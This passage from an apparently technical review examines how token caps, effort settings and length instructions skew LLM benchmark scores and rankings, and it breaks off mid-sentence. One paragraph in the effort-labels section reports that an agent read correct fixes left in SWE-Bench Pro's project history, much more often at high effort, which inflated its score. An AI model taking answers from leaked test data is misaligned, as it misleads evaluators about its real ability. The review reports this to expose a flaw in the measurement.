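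An output cap that was adequate for last year's model can be too low for this year's. Even with a cap of 4,096 tokens, Qwen3.5-27B scored 87.5% on 200 GSM8K questions with thinking on and 98.0% with it off. With thinking on, 144 of the 147 finished responses were correct, but only 31 of the 53 that the cap cut off were.

### Separate budgets for reasoning and answer

A tester can cap the reasoning trace and the final answer separately by using two calls. The first call generates the trace up to its cap. If the trace doesn't finish, a second call with thinking off takes the question and the partial trace as input and generates the answer under its own cap.

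The second call affects only the unfinished traces. If it answers a share e of them correctly, accuracy becomes F × p + (1 − F) × e, so the gain is:

gain = (1 − F) × (e − q)

In a pilot on 200 MATH-500 questions, 64 traces reached the cap of 4,096 tokens. Taking answers directly from those traces gave 24 correct answers (37.5%), while a second call gave 44 (68.8%). The 20 additional correct answers raised accuracy over all 200 questions by 10 percentage points.

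The second call uses extra tokens, but Nie and colleagues argue that adding them to the trace would have helped very little, because hardly any of the unfinished traces were within 512 tokens of completion. In thinking mode the model would have kept reasoning, whereas the second call made it answer.

In the full test on 500 questions, the model first tried each question with thinking off and used a reasoning trace only if that attempt hit its cap. Adding the separate answer call raised the score from 55.0% to 67.2% with a reasoning cap of 2,048 tokens, and from 71.8% to 74.0% with 4,096. The gain was smaller at 4,096 because more traces finished before reaching the cap. For Qwen3.5-27B, which writes longer traces, the same change at 4,096 tokens raised the average score from 45.0% to 79.5%.

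Separate budgets recover only part of the loss, because a partial trace may not contain enough to work out the answer. On GSM8K, a 256-token trace followed by a 256-token answer scored 67.6%, compared with 18% for the trace alone and 87% with thinking off and 256 tokens in total. Another variant reserved half of a 512-token cap for the answer. It had the same score (56.0%), average length and cut-off rate as an ordinary 512-token run, so the reservation may not have taken effect.

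Output caps also skew the paper's comparisons with simpler methods. On GSM8K, the two-call method scored 91.4% with 204 tokens, 4 points higher than the simpler method of turning thinking off, with a cap of 256 tokens. But that cap held the simpler method back. With a cap of 512, it scored 93.1% and used only 152 tokens on average.

On MATH-500, an improved version of the two-call method scored 78.8% with 2,645 generated tokens. Self-consistency over five answers with thinking off scored 76.6% with 2,685. The difference wasn't significant, and the second call also reread an average of 1,286 tokens of trace. A combination of the two methods used the majority answer when at least three of the five samples agreed, and the two-call method otherwise. It scored 83.6% with about 3,500 tokens, but the study didn't test self-consistency at that budget.

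### Rankings of four models under seven caps

An output cap can affect one model's two modes very differently, and it can also change how different models rank. Guedes de Souza and Panisson ran four open models (Llama-3.1 8B, Llama-3.3 70B, Qwen3-32B and GPT-OSS 20B) under seven caps from 64 to 4,096 tokens. They marked every unfinished response wrong and compared the top two models with McNemar's test, a paired test that uses only the questions that exactly one of the two models answered correctly.

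| Benchmark | Cap | Leader | Runner-up | Significant lead? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 256 | Llama-3.3 70B, 62.4% | GPT-OSS 20B, 48.6% | Yes |
| GSM8K | 512 | GPT-OSS 20B, 79.2% | Llama-3.3 70B, 76.6% | No |
| GSM8K | 1,024 | GPT-OSS 20B, 92.3% | Qwen3-32B, 80.2% | Yes |
| GSM8K | 4,096 | GPT-OSS 20B, 94.9% | Qwen3-32B, 91.7% | Yes |
| MATH-500 | 256 | Llama-3.3 70B, 21.3% | Llama-3.1 8B, 13.5% | Yes |
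| MATH-500 | 512 | Llama-3.3 70B, 49.4% | GPT-OSS 20B, 30.0% | Yes |
| MATH-500 | 1,024 | Llama-3.3 70B, 63.3% | GPT-OSS 20B, 48.2% | Yes |
| MATH-500 | 4,096 | GPT-OSS 20B, 70.8% | Llama-3.3 70B, 67.1% | No |
| GPQA Diamond | 256 | Llama-3.1 8B, 7.1% | Llama-3.3 70B, 4.5% | No |
| GPQA Diamond | 512 | Llama-3.1 8B, 21.2% | Llama-3.3 70B, 13.6% | Yes |
| GPQA Diamond | 1,024 | Llama-3.3 70B, 40.9% | GPT-OSS 20B, 27.8% | Yes |
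| GPQA Diamond | 4,096 | GPT-OSS 20B, 51.0% | Llama-3.3 70B, 50.0% | No |

On GSM8K, Llama-3.3 70B led GPT-OSS 20B by 14 points when output was capped at 256 tokens, but trailed it by 17 points at 4,096. This reversal is well supported. The difference at 512 tokens was not statistically significant, so the only uncertainty is the cap at which GPT-OSS 20B overtook Llama-3.3 70B.

At 4,096 tokens, GPT-OSS 20B closed large gaps with Llama-3.3 70B on MATH-500 and GPQA Diamond, but its leads there aren't statistically significant. The smallest model's lead on GPQA Diamond at 512 tokens passes the usual 5% threshold but wouldn't survive Holm's correction across the 12 tests. Its score of 21.2% is also below the 25% expected from random guessing on four-option questions, which is possible only because unfinished or unreadable answers count as wrong.

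The scoring program may have lowered Llama-3.3 70B's scores independently of the cap, because it recognized answers in only one exact format and may have missed correct ones. The model's accuracy levelled off at 77.6% on GSM8K, although the much smaller Qwen3-8B reached 93% in two other studies.

Guedes de Souza and Panisson also found 1,193 pairs of responses in which a model finished under both a lower and a higher cap but answered correctly only under the lower one. The prompts didn't mention the cap, and decoding was greedy, so a response that finished within 512 tokens should have come out the same with 4,096 allowed. The setup therefore doesn't fit their interpretation of these pairs as overthinking, in which additional reasoning ruins a correct answer.

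Variation between runs is a more likely cause. The models ran on commercial services, which can differ in hardware and rounding. Llama-3.1 8B ran on three services and accounted for 712 of the pairs. But using several services can't be the whole explanation, because Llama-3.3 70B ran on only one and accounted for 297 pairs.

### Three ways to score unfinished answers

Guedes de Souza and Panisson scored the responses in three ways: on all questions, on the questions that each model finished, and on the questions that all four models finished. These scores can rank models differently, as a hypothetical test of 100 questions shows. Model X finishes 50 questions and gets 45 right. Model Y finishes 90, including all 50 that X finished, and gets 72 right, including 47 of those 50.

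| Invented scores | Model X | Model Y |
|---|---|---|
| All questions | 45% | 72% |
| Questions each model finished | 90% | 80% |
| Questions both models finished | 90% | 94% |

Scoring all questions measures how often a model gives a correct answer within the cap. This favours models that write briefly, even if a wordier model would get more right with a high enough cap.

Scoring each model only on the questions it finished favours models that finish only the easy ones. X appears to beat Y by 10 points, although Y does better on the questions that X finished. A model could raise this score by running out of tokens on hard questions.

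The questions that every model finished form a common set that allows a paired comparison, but the wordiest model determines which questions remain, and they tend to be easy. At 4,096 tokens, the cap cut off Qwen3-32B on 59.7% of GPQA Diamond questions and Llama-3.3 70B on 0.5%. Only 71 of the 198 questions remained in the common set, and GPT-OSS 20B scored 85.9% on them, compared with 51.0% on the full benchmark. At lower caps the common set can shrink below 30 questions, and the researchers mark those results as unreliable.

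At 4,096 tokens, GPT-OSS 20B remained ahead of Qwen3-32B on the common questions of both GSM8K and GPQA Diamond, by 2.7 and 21.1 points, and both leads were significant. On MATH-500, the leader depends on the scoring rule. GPT-OSS 20B led on all questions with 71%, but Qwen3-32B led on the common questions with 86.7%, a lead for which Guedes de Souza and Panisson report no significance test. They attribute GPT-OSS 20B's overall lead to its finishing more often, not to better reasoning.

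None of these scores shows what would have happened if the unfinished responses had continued. The score would have been between F × p, if they had all turned out wrong, and F × p + (1 − F), if they had all turned out right. For Qwen3-32B on GPQA Diamond, that range is 60 points wide. The tester can narrow it only by running the model again with a higher cap, not by changing the scoring rule.

### Caps on newer models

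Zeng and colleagues train small models to reason more briefly and test them on competition problems from AIME 2025, MATH-500, AMC and OlympiadBench. To check whether cutting off the original model's output would work as well, they lowered Qwen3-4B's cap from 8,192 tokens to 2,048. Its average score fell from 62.4% to 31.9%, and 93.3% of responses hit the lower cap. The trained versions averaged about 2,000 tokens but scored 61.0% and 62.3%, close to the original model's score under the higher cap.

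The comparison with Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro is less sound. The paper reports that one of the trained versions of Qwen3-8B beat Gemini by 62.7% to 54.4% under "matched" budgets. But Qwen3-8B had a cap of 8,192 tokens, while the prompt told Gemini to think for at most 2,048. An appendix adds a Gemini run with a budget of about 8,000 tokens.

The published averages aren't comparable either, because Gemini's 54.4% weights each benchmark by its number of questions, while Qwen3-8B's 62.7% weights the four benchmarks equally. The last column below uses equal weights throughout.

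| Model and budget | AIME | MATH-500 | AMC | OlympiadBench | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained Qwen3-8B, 8K | 30.0% | 88.6% | 73.5% | 58.5% | 62.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, 2K | 10.0% | 79.2% | 37.3% | 40.1% | 41.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, 8K | 80.0% | 99.4% | 96.4% | 79.0% | 88.7% |

With equal weights, Qwen3-8B leads the restricted Gemini by 21.0 points. This lead is the sum of a method gap of 62.7 − 88.7 = −26.0 and a setting effect of 88.7 − 41.7 = +47.0. Gemini is far ahead when both models have about 8,000 tokens. In the appendix, Zeng and colleagues acknowledge that Gemini outperforms their models under the same nominal budget and argue that the models' main advantage is lower cost.

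With the larger budget, Gemini's average use rose only from 1,586 to 2,581 tokens per question, but it averaged 5,163 on AIME, where its score rose most. An average over easy and hard questions can make a cap look harmless even when the cap affects nearly every hard question.

Even a cap of 8,192 tokens was too low for some of the models that Zeng and colleagues tested. Many of the original Qwen3-8B's responses on AIME must have reached the cap, since they averaged 7,737 tokens. Another trained version scored 68.3% on average against the original's 61.9%, and the researchers say that finishing within the cap contributed to such gains. Running the original model with a higher cap would show how much. When the researchers raised the cap for the newer Qwen3.5-9B from 8,000 to 16,000 tokens, its score rose from 36.8% to 46.5%.

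### Choosing a cap

The way to avoid such errors is to measure how long the responses are before setting the cap. Verma recorded how many responses reached the limit at each step of the GSM8K test described in the opening section:

| Token cap | Accuracy | Cut off |
|---|---|---|
| 128 | 4.85% | 99.1% |
| 256 | 51.55% | 59.2% |
| 512 | 92.04% | 3.0% |
| 1,024 | 93.18% | 0.2% |

Accuracy levels off once nearly all responses finish. Verma advises choosing the cap on a set of questions held back from the main test, raising it until almost no response reaches it and the score is within a preset tolerance of its plateau. The second condition matters for models that sometimes repeat themselves endlessly, because their endless responses will reach any cap.

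An output cap that is long enough in one test may be too short in another, even for the same model. At 256 tokens, Qwen3-8B scored 51.55% on GSM8K in Verma's test, while Nie and colleagues got 87.5% with thinking off. The cap cut off 59% of responses in Verma's test and about 11% in Nie and colleagues' test. Prompts that encourage longer working could explain the difference. At 512 tokens, the two scores differed by no more than about a percentage point.

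Verma recommends publishing every score with the cap, the distribution of actual lengths, the share of responses that reached the cap, and the conditions that ended generation. For reasoning models, he also recommends counting the trace and the answer separately. A single total would not show why Qwen3-8B scored 8.4% with thinking on and a cap of 256 tokens. Its traces averaged 256 tokens, leaving none for its answers.

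If a response reaches a cap of 2,048 tokens, the tester knows only that its full length is greater than 2,048. Counting it as 2,048 tokens makes the estimated average length too low. Nie and colleagues handled this with the Kaplan–Meier estimator, which medical researchers use to estimate survival times when some patients are still alive at the end of a study. Small pilots can also miss rare long responses. If none of 50 pilot responses reaches the cap, the true share of responses that would reach it could still be about 6%.

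These measurements are still needed when thinking is turned off. Marie (2026), in *Disable “Thinking,” Still Get Thousands of Tokens*, found that several recent models sold as "instruct" models, which should answer directly, generate thousands of tokens of trial and error on AIME problems. In Zeng and colleagues' tests, Qwen3-4B-Instruct averaged 5,721 tokens on AIME without a thinking mode. An experiment that compares models labelled "thinking" and "non-thinking" may therefore be comparing two lengths of reasoning.

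Marie also suggests saving money by basing the cap on measured output lengths. If a model usually succeeds after about 10,000 tokens, a cap of 15,000 would stop longer attempts, on the assumption that they are unlikely to succeed. He calls this a strong assumption, and it would be a poor one for comparing methods on hard problems, where the longest attempts may be the ones that matter.

When several models share a cap, it has to be high enough for the model with the longest responses. Raising the cap doesn't lengthen responses that would have finished anyway, but it can greatly increase token use when a model repeats itself endlessly or when an agent can use millions of tokens on one task.

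### A missed deadline or a bad measurement

Nie and colleagues treat the cap as a real constraint, since companies use caps to control cost and delay. On this view, the score should count a cut-off response as a failure, because a customer who receives half a reasoning trace has no answer, however good the reasoning was. Verma argues that a score can't be read as a measure of capability when a substantial share of responses end at the cap. Guedes de Souza and Panisson accept both uses.

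The deadline view is right when the cap comes from an actual application, but it doesn't justify every low cap in a published comparison. Zeng and colleagues capped Gemini's output to save money on their own tests, so its 10% score on AIME doesn't reflect a deadline that any user faced.

A common token cap also doesn't equalize how long users wait or how much they pay, because models differ in speed and price per token. A model that generates tokens twice as fast as another can write twice as many before the same deadline.

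Someone with a real deadline would also choose settings that suit it, such as turning thinking off or lowering the effort setting. At 512 tokens on GSM8K, GPT-OSS 20B had the best score in the four-model ranking, 79.2%. In the study by Nie and colleagues, Qwen3-32B answered 118 of 120 GSM8K questions correctly (98.3%) under the same cap with thinking off. The prompts and question samples differed, but those differences alone probably don't explain the 19-point gap. In the ranking, Qwen3-32B ran with its reasoning trace and scored 7.7% at 256 tokens. A company that needed short answers could easily have rejected it because of that score, although it may have been the best of the four for that purpose.

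## Effort settings and length instructions compared at the same stopping point

Someone who wants shorter reasoning can ask for it in the prompt, choose a lower effort setting, or have software cut the reasoning off and prompt the model for an answer. If the reasoning gets shorter and accuracy stays about the same, the model may have reached good answers earlier, or it may only have stopped sooner. To distinguish these explanations, Carlon, Ginis and Algaba (2026), in *Shorter Reasoning, Earlier Answers?*, stopped two runs of the same question at the same token count and compared the answers.

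### Three ways to limit reasoning

A length instruction is a sentence in the prompt, such as a request to reason for at most 512 tokens, and the software does not enforce it.

An effort setting is a label, such as low, medium or high, that the developer has trained the model to respond to. Raschka's *Controlling Reasoning Effort in LLMs* describes two common training methods: fine-tuning on examples whose traces have the desired length, and reinforcement learning with a length penalty that is larger at low effort. Kimi K3, for example, normally earned a reward of +1 for a correct answer on simple checkable tasks, but −1 for any response that exceeded the budget for its effort level. Such training changes the typical length but doesn't limit the length of a single run.

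An external stop works like the separate reasoning budget in the previous section. When the trace reaches the limit, the software inserts the marker that closes it, and the model then writes its answer. NVIDIA prepared Nemotron 3 Ultra for this by training it on traces cut at random points. Qwen3 can also answer from a partial trace, although its developers didn't train it to.

Only the external stop guarantees a limit on the trace. Unlike an ordinary output cap, it also leaves room for an answer, but it requires control over the generation process, which users of commercial models often lack.

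### Stated limits and actual lengths

Models follow length instructions poorly. When Verma asked Qwen3-8B to solve GSM8K problems with 256 reasoning tokens, it used 433 on average. When he allowed 1,024, it used 735. Accuracy was about the same at every stated budget.

Carlon and colleagues tested Qwen3-14B with a prompt that stated a limit and asked the model for a strategy to suit it. The table shows the results on GPQA Diamond, with three runs per question. The last column, calculated from their published counts, shows how many runs stayed within the same limit when the prompt didn't mention one.

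| Stated limit | Median trace | Within limit, told | Within limit, not told |
|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 3,741 | 1.9% | 0.5% |
| 2,048 | 3,647 | 29.6% | 24.2% |
| 8,192 | 3,699 | 90.6% | 83.7% |
| 16,384 | 3,925 | 99.2% | 99.2% |

Without a stated limit, the median trace was 4,487 tokens long. Stating a limit in the prompt shortened traces by 12% to 17% across GPQA Diamond and MMLU-Pro, but raising that limit 32-fold barely changed their length. Although 99.2% of runs stayed within the loosest limit, this isn't evidence that the instruction worked, because just as many did so without being told.

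The specific number in a length instruction seems to have little effect. On MMLU-Pro, a prompt that mentioned a limited budget without giving a figure cut the median trace from 1,083 tokens to 874, while a prompt with a stated limit of 512 cut it to 900. Carlon and colleagues also trained a simple classifier to predict the stated limit from the model's activations. On GPQA Diamond, it picked the right one of four limits 94% of the time at the end of the prompt, but did no better than chance 64 tokens into the trace. This suggests that the activations no longer encode the limit by then, though a more sensitive classifier might still detect it.

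### Stopping both runs at the same token

To compare accuracy at equal length, Carlon and colleagues generated one run with the instruction and one without, then examined both at the same token count. If a run had already finished, they kept its answer. Otherwise, they closed the trace and took the model's most probable answer letter.

They checked this forced answer in two ways. On traces that had finished naturally, it matched the model's own answer at least 98.3% of the time. When they replaced Qwen3-14B's partial trace with equally long reasoning about a different question, accuracy fell by 17.8 points, so the forced answers depend on the reasoning in the partial trace.

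The table shows how many percentage points the stated limit added to accuracy at each stopping point.

| Stopping point | GPQA Diamond | MMLU-Pro |
|---|---|---|
| 512 | −0.5 | +2.0 |
| 2,048 | +0.7 | +0.7 |
| 8,192 | +0.7 | −0.9 |
| 16,384 | +1.3 | +0.1 |

Only the 2-point gain on MMLU-Pro at 512 tokens is statistically distinguishable from zero. The instruction saves some tokens with little or no loss of accuracy, but it doesn't consistently improve the model's answers at a given length.

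A different instruction, which asked for very concise reasoning and a usable answer quickly without naming a number, did better under a tight deadline. On 500 MMLU-Pro questions with eight runs each, it raised accuracy at 512 tokens from 59.7% to 63.5%. Part of this gain came from finishing sooner. The early reasoning was also more useful, since among pairs in which neither run had finished, the concise runs were 2.7 points more accurate when both answered under the same prompt.

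The gain shrank to 1.0 point at 2,048 tokens, and that estimate is uncertain. In a separate set of runs with less complete records, the concise instruction lowered MMLU-Pro accuracy by 2.1 points at 8,192 tokens and 2.7 points at 16,384. It made almost no difference on GPQA Diamond at 512 tokens.

### Low effort finishes first

To compare effort settings, Carlon and colleagues used OpenAI's open models gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b. They let a low- or medium-effort run finish, then stopped a high-effort run on the same question at the same length.

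| Model and benchmark | Lower effort | Lower effort, finished | High effort, stopped there |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20b, GPQA Diamond | Low | 55.9% | 41.4% |
| 20b, GPQA Diamond | Medium | 64.9% | 47.5% |
| 20b, MMLU-Pro | Low | 64.2% | 43.3% |
| 20b, MMLU-Pro | Medium | 72.4% | 54.4% |
| 120b, GPQA Diamond | Low | 65.0% | 41.4% |
| 120b, GPQA Diamond | Medium | 68.5% | 44.9% |
| 120b, MMLU-Pro | Low | 75.5% | 49.2% |
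| 120b, MMLU-Pro | Medium | 79.1% | 54.9% |

The lower effort setting leads by 14.5 to 26.3 points, but the design favours it because the stopping point is always when the lower-effort run finishes, and the high-effort run is nearly always still working then.

A fixed stop at 512 tokens removes that advantage, and the lead falls to between 2.8 and 19.0 points. The largest lead was low effort's on GPQA Diamond with gpt-oss-120b, which breaks down as follows:

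| State at 512 tokens | Share of pairs | Points added to low effort's lead |
|---|---|---|
| Only low effort finished | 73.7% | +15.8 |
| Neither finished | 22.2% | +3.2 |
| Both finished | 4.0% | 0.0 |

In all eight comparisons, most of the lower-effort setting's lead came from pairs in which only the lower-effort run had finished. When neither run had finished, the difference was never statistically significant. Lower effort therefore does better under a short deadline mainly because more of its runs have produced an answer by then, and there is little sign that its unfinished reasoning is better.

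Low effort can outscore high effort even when the model isn't stopped very early. On Omni-MATH-2, a set of olympiad-level problems, gpt-oss-120b scored 60.6% at low effort and 52.7% at high effort when stopped at 4,096 tokens, though this test used only one run per setting.

High effort can outperform low effort when the model is allowed to finish. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 41.5% at low effort and 66.0% at high effort on the 200 mathematics problems of *OckBench*, which did not stop traces early.

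With lower effort, the model was also confidently wrong more often, which accuracy doesn't measure. It gave the correct option a probability below 1 in 10,000 in 21% to 36% of the finished lower-effort runs, compared with 0.2% to 12% of the interrupted high-effort runs. An application that uses these probabilities, for example to decide when to ask a person for help, might do better with the interrupted runs, whose answers are less accurate but less overconfident.

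### Why unfinished runs are a biased sample

One might try to remove the benefit of finishing early by scoring only the runs that are still going. But models tend to finish easy questions first, so the questions left at each later stopping point are harder. The results for gpt-oss-20b on MMLU-Pro show how misleading this can be:

| Stopping point | Still reasoning | Accuracy of those runs | Accuracy of all runs |
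|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 43.4% | 43.4% |
| 512 | 40.0% | 35.5% | 64.1% |
| 2,048 | 10.0% | 24.0% | 71.1% |

Going by the unfinished runs alone, reasoning seems to make the model worse. Over all runs, accuracy rises by nearly 28 points.

Comparing two effort settings this way adds another bias, because low effort leaves fewer questions unfinished, and those questions are probably harder on average. Using only pairs in which both runs are unfinished compares the settings on the same questions, but it can leave very few questions, as with the common set of finished questions in the previous section. With Qwen3-14B at 8,192 tokens, only 25 of the 198 GPQA Diamond questions had such a pair. Carlon and colleagues therefore use these pairs to explain a difference in overall accuracy, not as a substitute for measuring it.

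### Forced answers in code generation

External stops can help more when a model would otherwise never reach its answer. In *Reasoning-Trace Overflow in Code Generation*, Twist, Yannakoudakis and Zhang (2026) gave seven open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters an output budget of 32,000 tokens on six sets of coding tasks. On several combinations of model and benchmark, more than half the runs used the whole budget without finishing the reasoning trace. In 94% of all runs that ended this way, the model had started repeating itself.

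Asking models to use at most 8,000 reasoning tokens didn't reliably keep them under that limit. The share of runs that went over it fell from 36% to 22% for OLMo3-7B, changed much less for most other models, and rose for OpenReason-7B. Prompts that asked for brevity without giving a number could lower scores. Two of them lowered Qwen3-32B's score by 17 to 19 points, although it rarely ran out of tokens without them.

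Twist and colleagues then closed the reasoning trace at fixed points from 0 to 28,000 tokens, leaving the rest of the budget for the code. CodeReason-7B's solve rate was almost 20 percentage points higher at its best stopping point than with unrestricted reasoning. Three other models also gained, and the larger Qwen models matched or slightly exceeded their usual scores. OpenReason-7B did best with no reasoning.

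These gains are upper bounds, because the researchers picked each model's best stopping point using the same tasks they scored it on. Someone choosing a stopping point in advance would probably do somewhat worse. The best stopping point also depended on the task. On short questions about what a piece of code does, the Qwen models got most of the benefit within a few thousand tokens, while on hard programming problems the larger ones often kept improving.

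Twist and colleagues also report tokens per correct answer, which fell from about 300,000 to 61,000 for Llama-R1-8B at its best stopping point. The first figure is much higher than the roughly 52,000 implied by the model's averages of 15,000 tokens per task and 29% correct, probably because they calculated the ratio for each benchmark and then averaged the six results. A benchmark with hardly any correct answers can dominate that average.

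### The same label at different providers

Effort labels have no common scale. "High" is the middle of three settings for Kimi K3 and the lowest setting with reasoning turned on for GLM-5.2. Inkling, an open model from Thinking Machines Lab, takes a number between 0 and 1 instead.

Even for one model, an effort label doesn't correspond to a fixed amount of computing. *What Effort Level Should I Choose?* (Sun, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) tested eight recent models, including GPT-5.6, Claude Sonnet 5 and Kimi K3. It compared spending on tasks that a model solved at every effort level, so extra successes couldn't explain extra spending. Effort worked like a multiplier on spending rather than a cap. Moving GPT-5.6-sol from low to xhigh multiplied its cost by 2.5 on Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, and by 4.5 on the software-engineering benchmark SWE-Bench Pro.

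Turning reasoning off can cost more than using low effort. On agent tasks, GPT-5.6-luna cost 4.6 times as much with reasoning off as at low effort. It averaged 21.5 model calls instead of 5.4, and each call had to process the growing history again.

Higher effort can also make an agent more likely to look up the answer. The SWE-Bench Pro environment accidentally included the correct fixes in the project history, and GPT-5.6-sol read the fix on 15.9% of tasks at low effort and 75.0% at xhigh. When Sun and colleagues removed the history and restricted internet access, the model's score at xhigh fell from 77.3% to 59.1%, so some of the apparent benefit of more reasoning had come from looking up the answer.

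One recommended procedure starts at the lowest effort and moves up only after an answer fails a correctness check. It matched or beat the highest setting on every benchmark, but it gets several attempts and a reliable checker, while the fixed setting usually gets one attempt. A fairer comparison would use repeated runs at a single effort level with the same checker.

Some evaluators deliberately leave token use unmatched. *Playing log(N)-Questions over Wikipedia Abstracts* (2026) compares models in a guessing game at each provider's highest setting, on the grounds that equal token counts would force models into settings they weren't designed for. The study had to run Gemini 3.8 Flash at medium effort instead, because at high effort it used 30,000 to 61,000 tokens reasoning on a single call and ran out of room for its answer. At medium, it still beat both rivals running at high. This approach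 suits a customer choosing between products, but it can't show which model reasons better with the same resources.

The same token cap restricts some models much more than others. In tests by Zeng and colleagues with no practical limit, six models' average trace lengths ranged from 4,844 tokens (Gemini-3-Flash) to 18,099 (Qwen-3.6-Plus). Models with shorter traces generally lost less accuracy under a cap.

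### Counting reasoning tokens

Token counts from different providers aren't directly comparable either. Their tokenizers differ, as described earlier, and a token from a large model usually takes more computation than one from a small model.

The reported counts can also be wrong. In tests of models from mid-2025, Nous Research's *Measuring Thinking Efficiency in Reasoning Models* found that Anthropic's interface reported the length of the summarised trace instead of the original. For some other models, the reported length of the reasoning was greater than that of the entire response containing it, which is impossible.

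Nous Research therefore compared total completion tokens, which providers usually bill for. When a reasoning count failed its checks and the trace was hidden, it estimated the count by dividing the answer's length in characters by 3.1 and subtracting the result from the total. For a response billed at 2,000 tokens with a 620-character answer, the estimate would be about 1,800 reasoning tokens. Its accuracy depends on the billed total being correct and on the answer averaging close to 3.1 characters per token.

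Errors in these counts matter because reasoning makes up most of the output. In *The Reasoning Tax* (2026), reasoning accounted for a median of 94.7% of the cost of generated tokens. Sun and colleagues argue that providers should make reasoning charges verifiable.

### Benchmarks of token efficiency

Efficiency benchmarks usually don't limit how much each model writes, and they combine its accuracy and token use in one score, so the ranking can depend on the formula for that score.

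OckBench subtracts a penalty from accuracy. If T is the average number of output tokens, its published scores fit this formula (the printed version lacks the 1):

score = accuracy − 10 × log₁₀(1 + T/10,000)

The penalty is 3 points at 10,000 tokens and 7 points at 40,000, so accuracy dominates. Kaiser, Frigessi and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, instead divide the number of correct answers by the total number of tokens. Applying both measures to OckBench's results for GPT-5.2 gives opposite rankings:

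| Effort | Average tokens | Accuracy | OckBench score | Correct answers per 1,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 5,003 | 41.5% | 39.7 | 0.083 |
| Medium | 15,683 | 63.0% | 58.9 | 0.040 |
| High | 19,541 | 66.0% | 61.3 | 0.034 |

High effort is best by OckBench's score, and low effort is best by correct answers per token. Correct answers per token suits someone with many interchangeable tasks and a fixed supply of tokens. It is less suitable when each question matters, because a model can score well on it by answering easy questions briefly and failing the rest.

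OckBench's developers selected the problems on which models' token use varied most, so the gaps between models are probably larger than in ordinary use. They also set the constants in the ranking formula so that capable commercial models and the larger models in each family would score highest, on the theory that more capable models reason more concisely. The ranking therefore can't serve as independent evidence for that theory.

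Kaiser and colleagues make their efficiency ratio more informative by splitting it into the share of runs that finish, the accuracy of those runs and their average length. On CogniLoad, which tests how well models track changing facts about several people, the 2025 models o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 76% and 75%. Gemini used 14,416 tokens per question and o4-mini 6,232, so o4-mini was about 2.3 times as efficient. The breakdown shows that Gemini was usually right when it finished but often hit the combined input and output limit of 32,768 tokens.

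## Frontier models tested far beyond the usual token budget

Most of the caps described so far were between 64 and 32,000 tokens. Agents, which run a model in a loop so that it can use tools and act on the results, can consume millions of tokens on one task, and evaluators cap them too. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) measured how much agents gain from budgets well above the usual ones. The researchers work at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models.

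### Six models, five benchmarks and one agent program

The main experiment used three Anthropic models (Opus 4, 4.5 and 4.6) and three OpenAI models (GPT-5, 5.2 and 5.4), released between May 2025 and March 2026. Each ran on all five benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Content | Tasks | Tokens per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench | Command-line tasks | 86 | 10 million |
| SWE-Bench Pro | Changes to real software projects | 100 | 30 million |
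| FrontierMath | Expert-level mathematics | 12 | 10 million |
| HealthBench Hard | Medical conversations, graded on physicians' criteria | 100 | 10 million |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Expert questions from many fields | 100 | 5 million |

All the models ran in the same simple agent program. They could run code on the first three benchmarks, but could only reason and submit answers on the other two. The budget counted every token a model read or wrote, including the history it reread at each step. With a history of 130,000 tokens, 10 million tokens would allow only about 77 steps. When the history passed that length, the program had the model summarise its earlier steps and continue from the summary, a technique called compaction.

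A model could submit up to 999 answers per attempt. In one condition, the program acknowledged each answer without indicating whether it was right. In the other, it reported whether each answer was correct (or, on HealthBench, how many points it earned) and ended the attempt after a fully correct answer. Each model made five attempts per task in each condition. To prevent endless loops, a small grading model ended an attempt when three or more answers in a row meant the same thing.

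### Gains beyond the usual budget

McFadyen and colleagues took the usual budgets from published evaluations. When an evaluation gave only a time or turn limit, they converted it to tokens using their own runs. When the limits varied, they measured gains from the highest. The last column of the table shows each gain divided by the number of tenfold increases between the two budgets.

| Benchmark | Usual budget | Tested budget | Gain in points | Gain per tenfold increase |
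|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 ± 11.0 | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 ± 10.4 | 6.3 |
| Terminal-Bench | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 ± 1.0 | 9.2 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 ± 0.3 | 1.0 |
| HealthBench Hard | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 ± 0.4 | 0.1 |

Terminal-Bench's budget rose by only 37%, which may be why it seems to have little left to gain. Its gain per tenfold increase is close to FrontierMath's, although the range tested is too narrow to show whether that rate would continue. The gain also depends on the starting budget. Terminal-Bench's was 7.3 million tokens, which corresponds to its longest time limit, 3.3 hours, while its median limit is 15 minutes. AISI's *More compute, more capability*, a summary of the research, starts at 1 million tokens instead and reports that raising the budget to 10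 million improved performance on the two software benchmarks by about 25%.

The starting point for Humanity's Last Exam is probably too low. Published tests limit output to 64,000 tokens, but McFadyen and colleagues compared that limit with their count of all tokens, including those the model reread. Some of the 11.9 points may therefore lie within the usual budget.

The wide spreads around the two largest gains suggest that some models gained very little and others about twice the average. FrontierMath had only 12 tasks, so solving a single task in every attempt would add 8.3 points to a model's score. The average gain amounts to 14 more successful attempts out of 120 per model. The problems are public, and newer models may have seen some of them in training.

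### The cumulative success curve

To avoid running every model separately at every budget, McFadyen and colleagues recorded how many tokens each attempt had used when it first reached its best score. On a benchmark with right and wrong answers, let κᵢ be the token count at which attempt i first submitted a correct answer. The attempt counts as 0 before κᵢ and as 1 from then on. With N attempts, the height of the curve at t tokens is:

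S(t) = (number of attempts with κᵢ ≤ t) / N

Suppose a model makes five attempts. Four succeed, after 0.4, 0.9, 3 and 7 million tokens, and the fifth fails. The success rate is 40% at 1 million tokens, 60% at 5 million and 80% at 10 million. An evaluator who stopped at 1 million would have reported half the score at 10 million.

Reading low-budget scores from long runs assumes that the agent would have worked the same way under a lower limit. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, points out in a July 2026 note that people and agents may choose a different strategy if they know their budget. An agent limited to 1 million tokens might quickly submit an answer that it would have checked for longer under a higher limit.

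If the curve is still rising at the end of the test, the score is a lower bound on what the model could achieve with more tokens. To decide whether it was still rising, McFadyen and colleagues estimated the growth rate from the last doubling of the budget:

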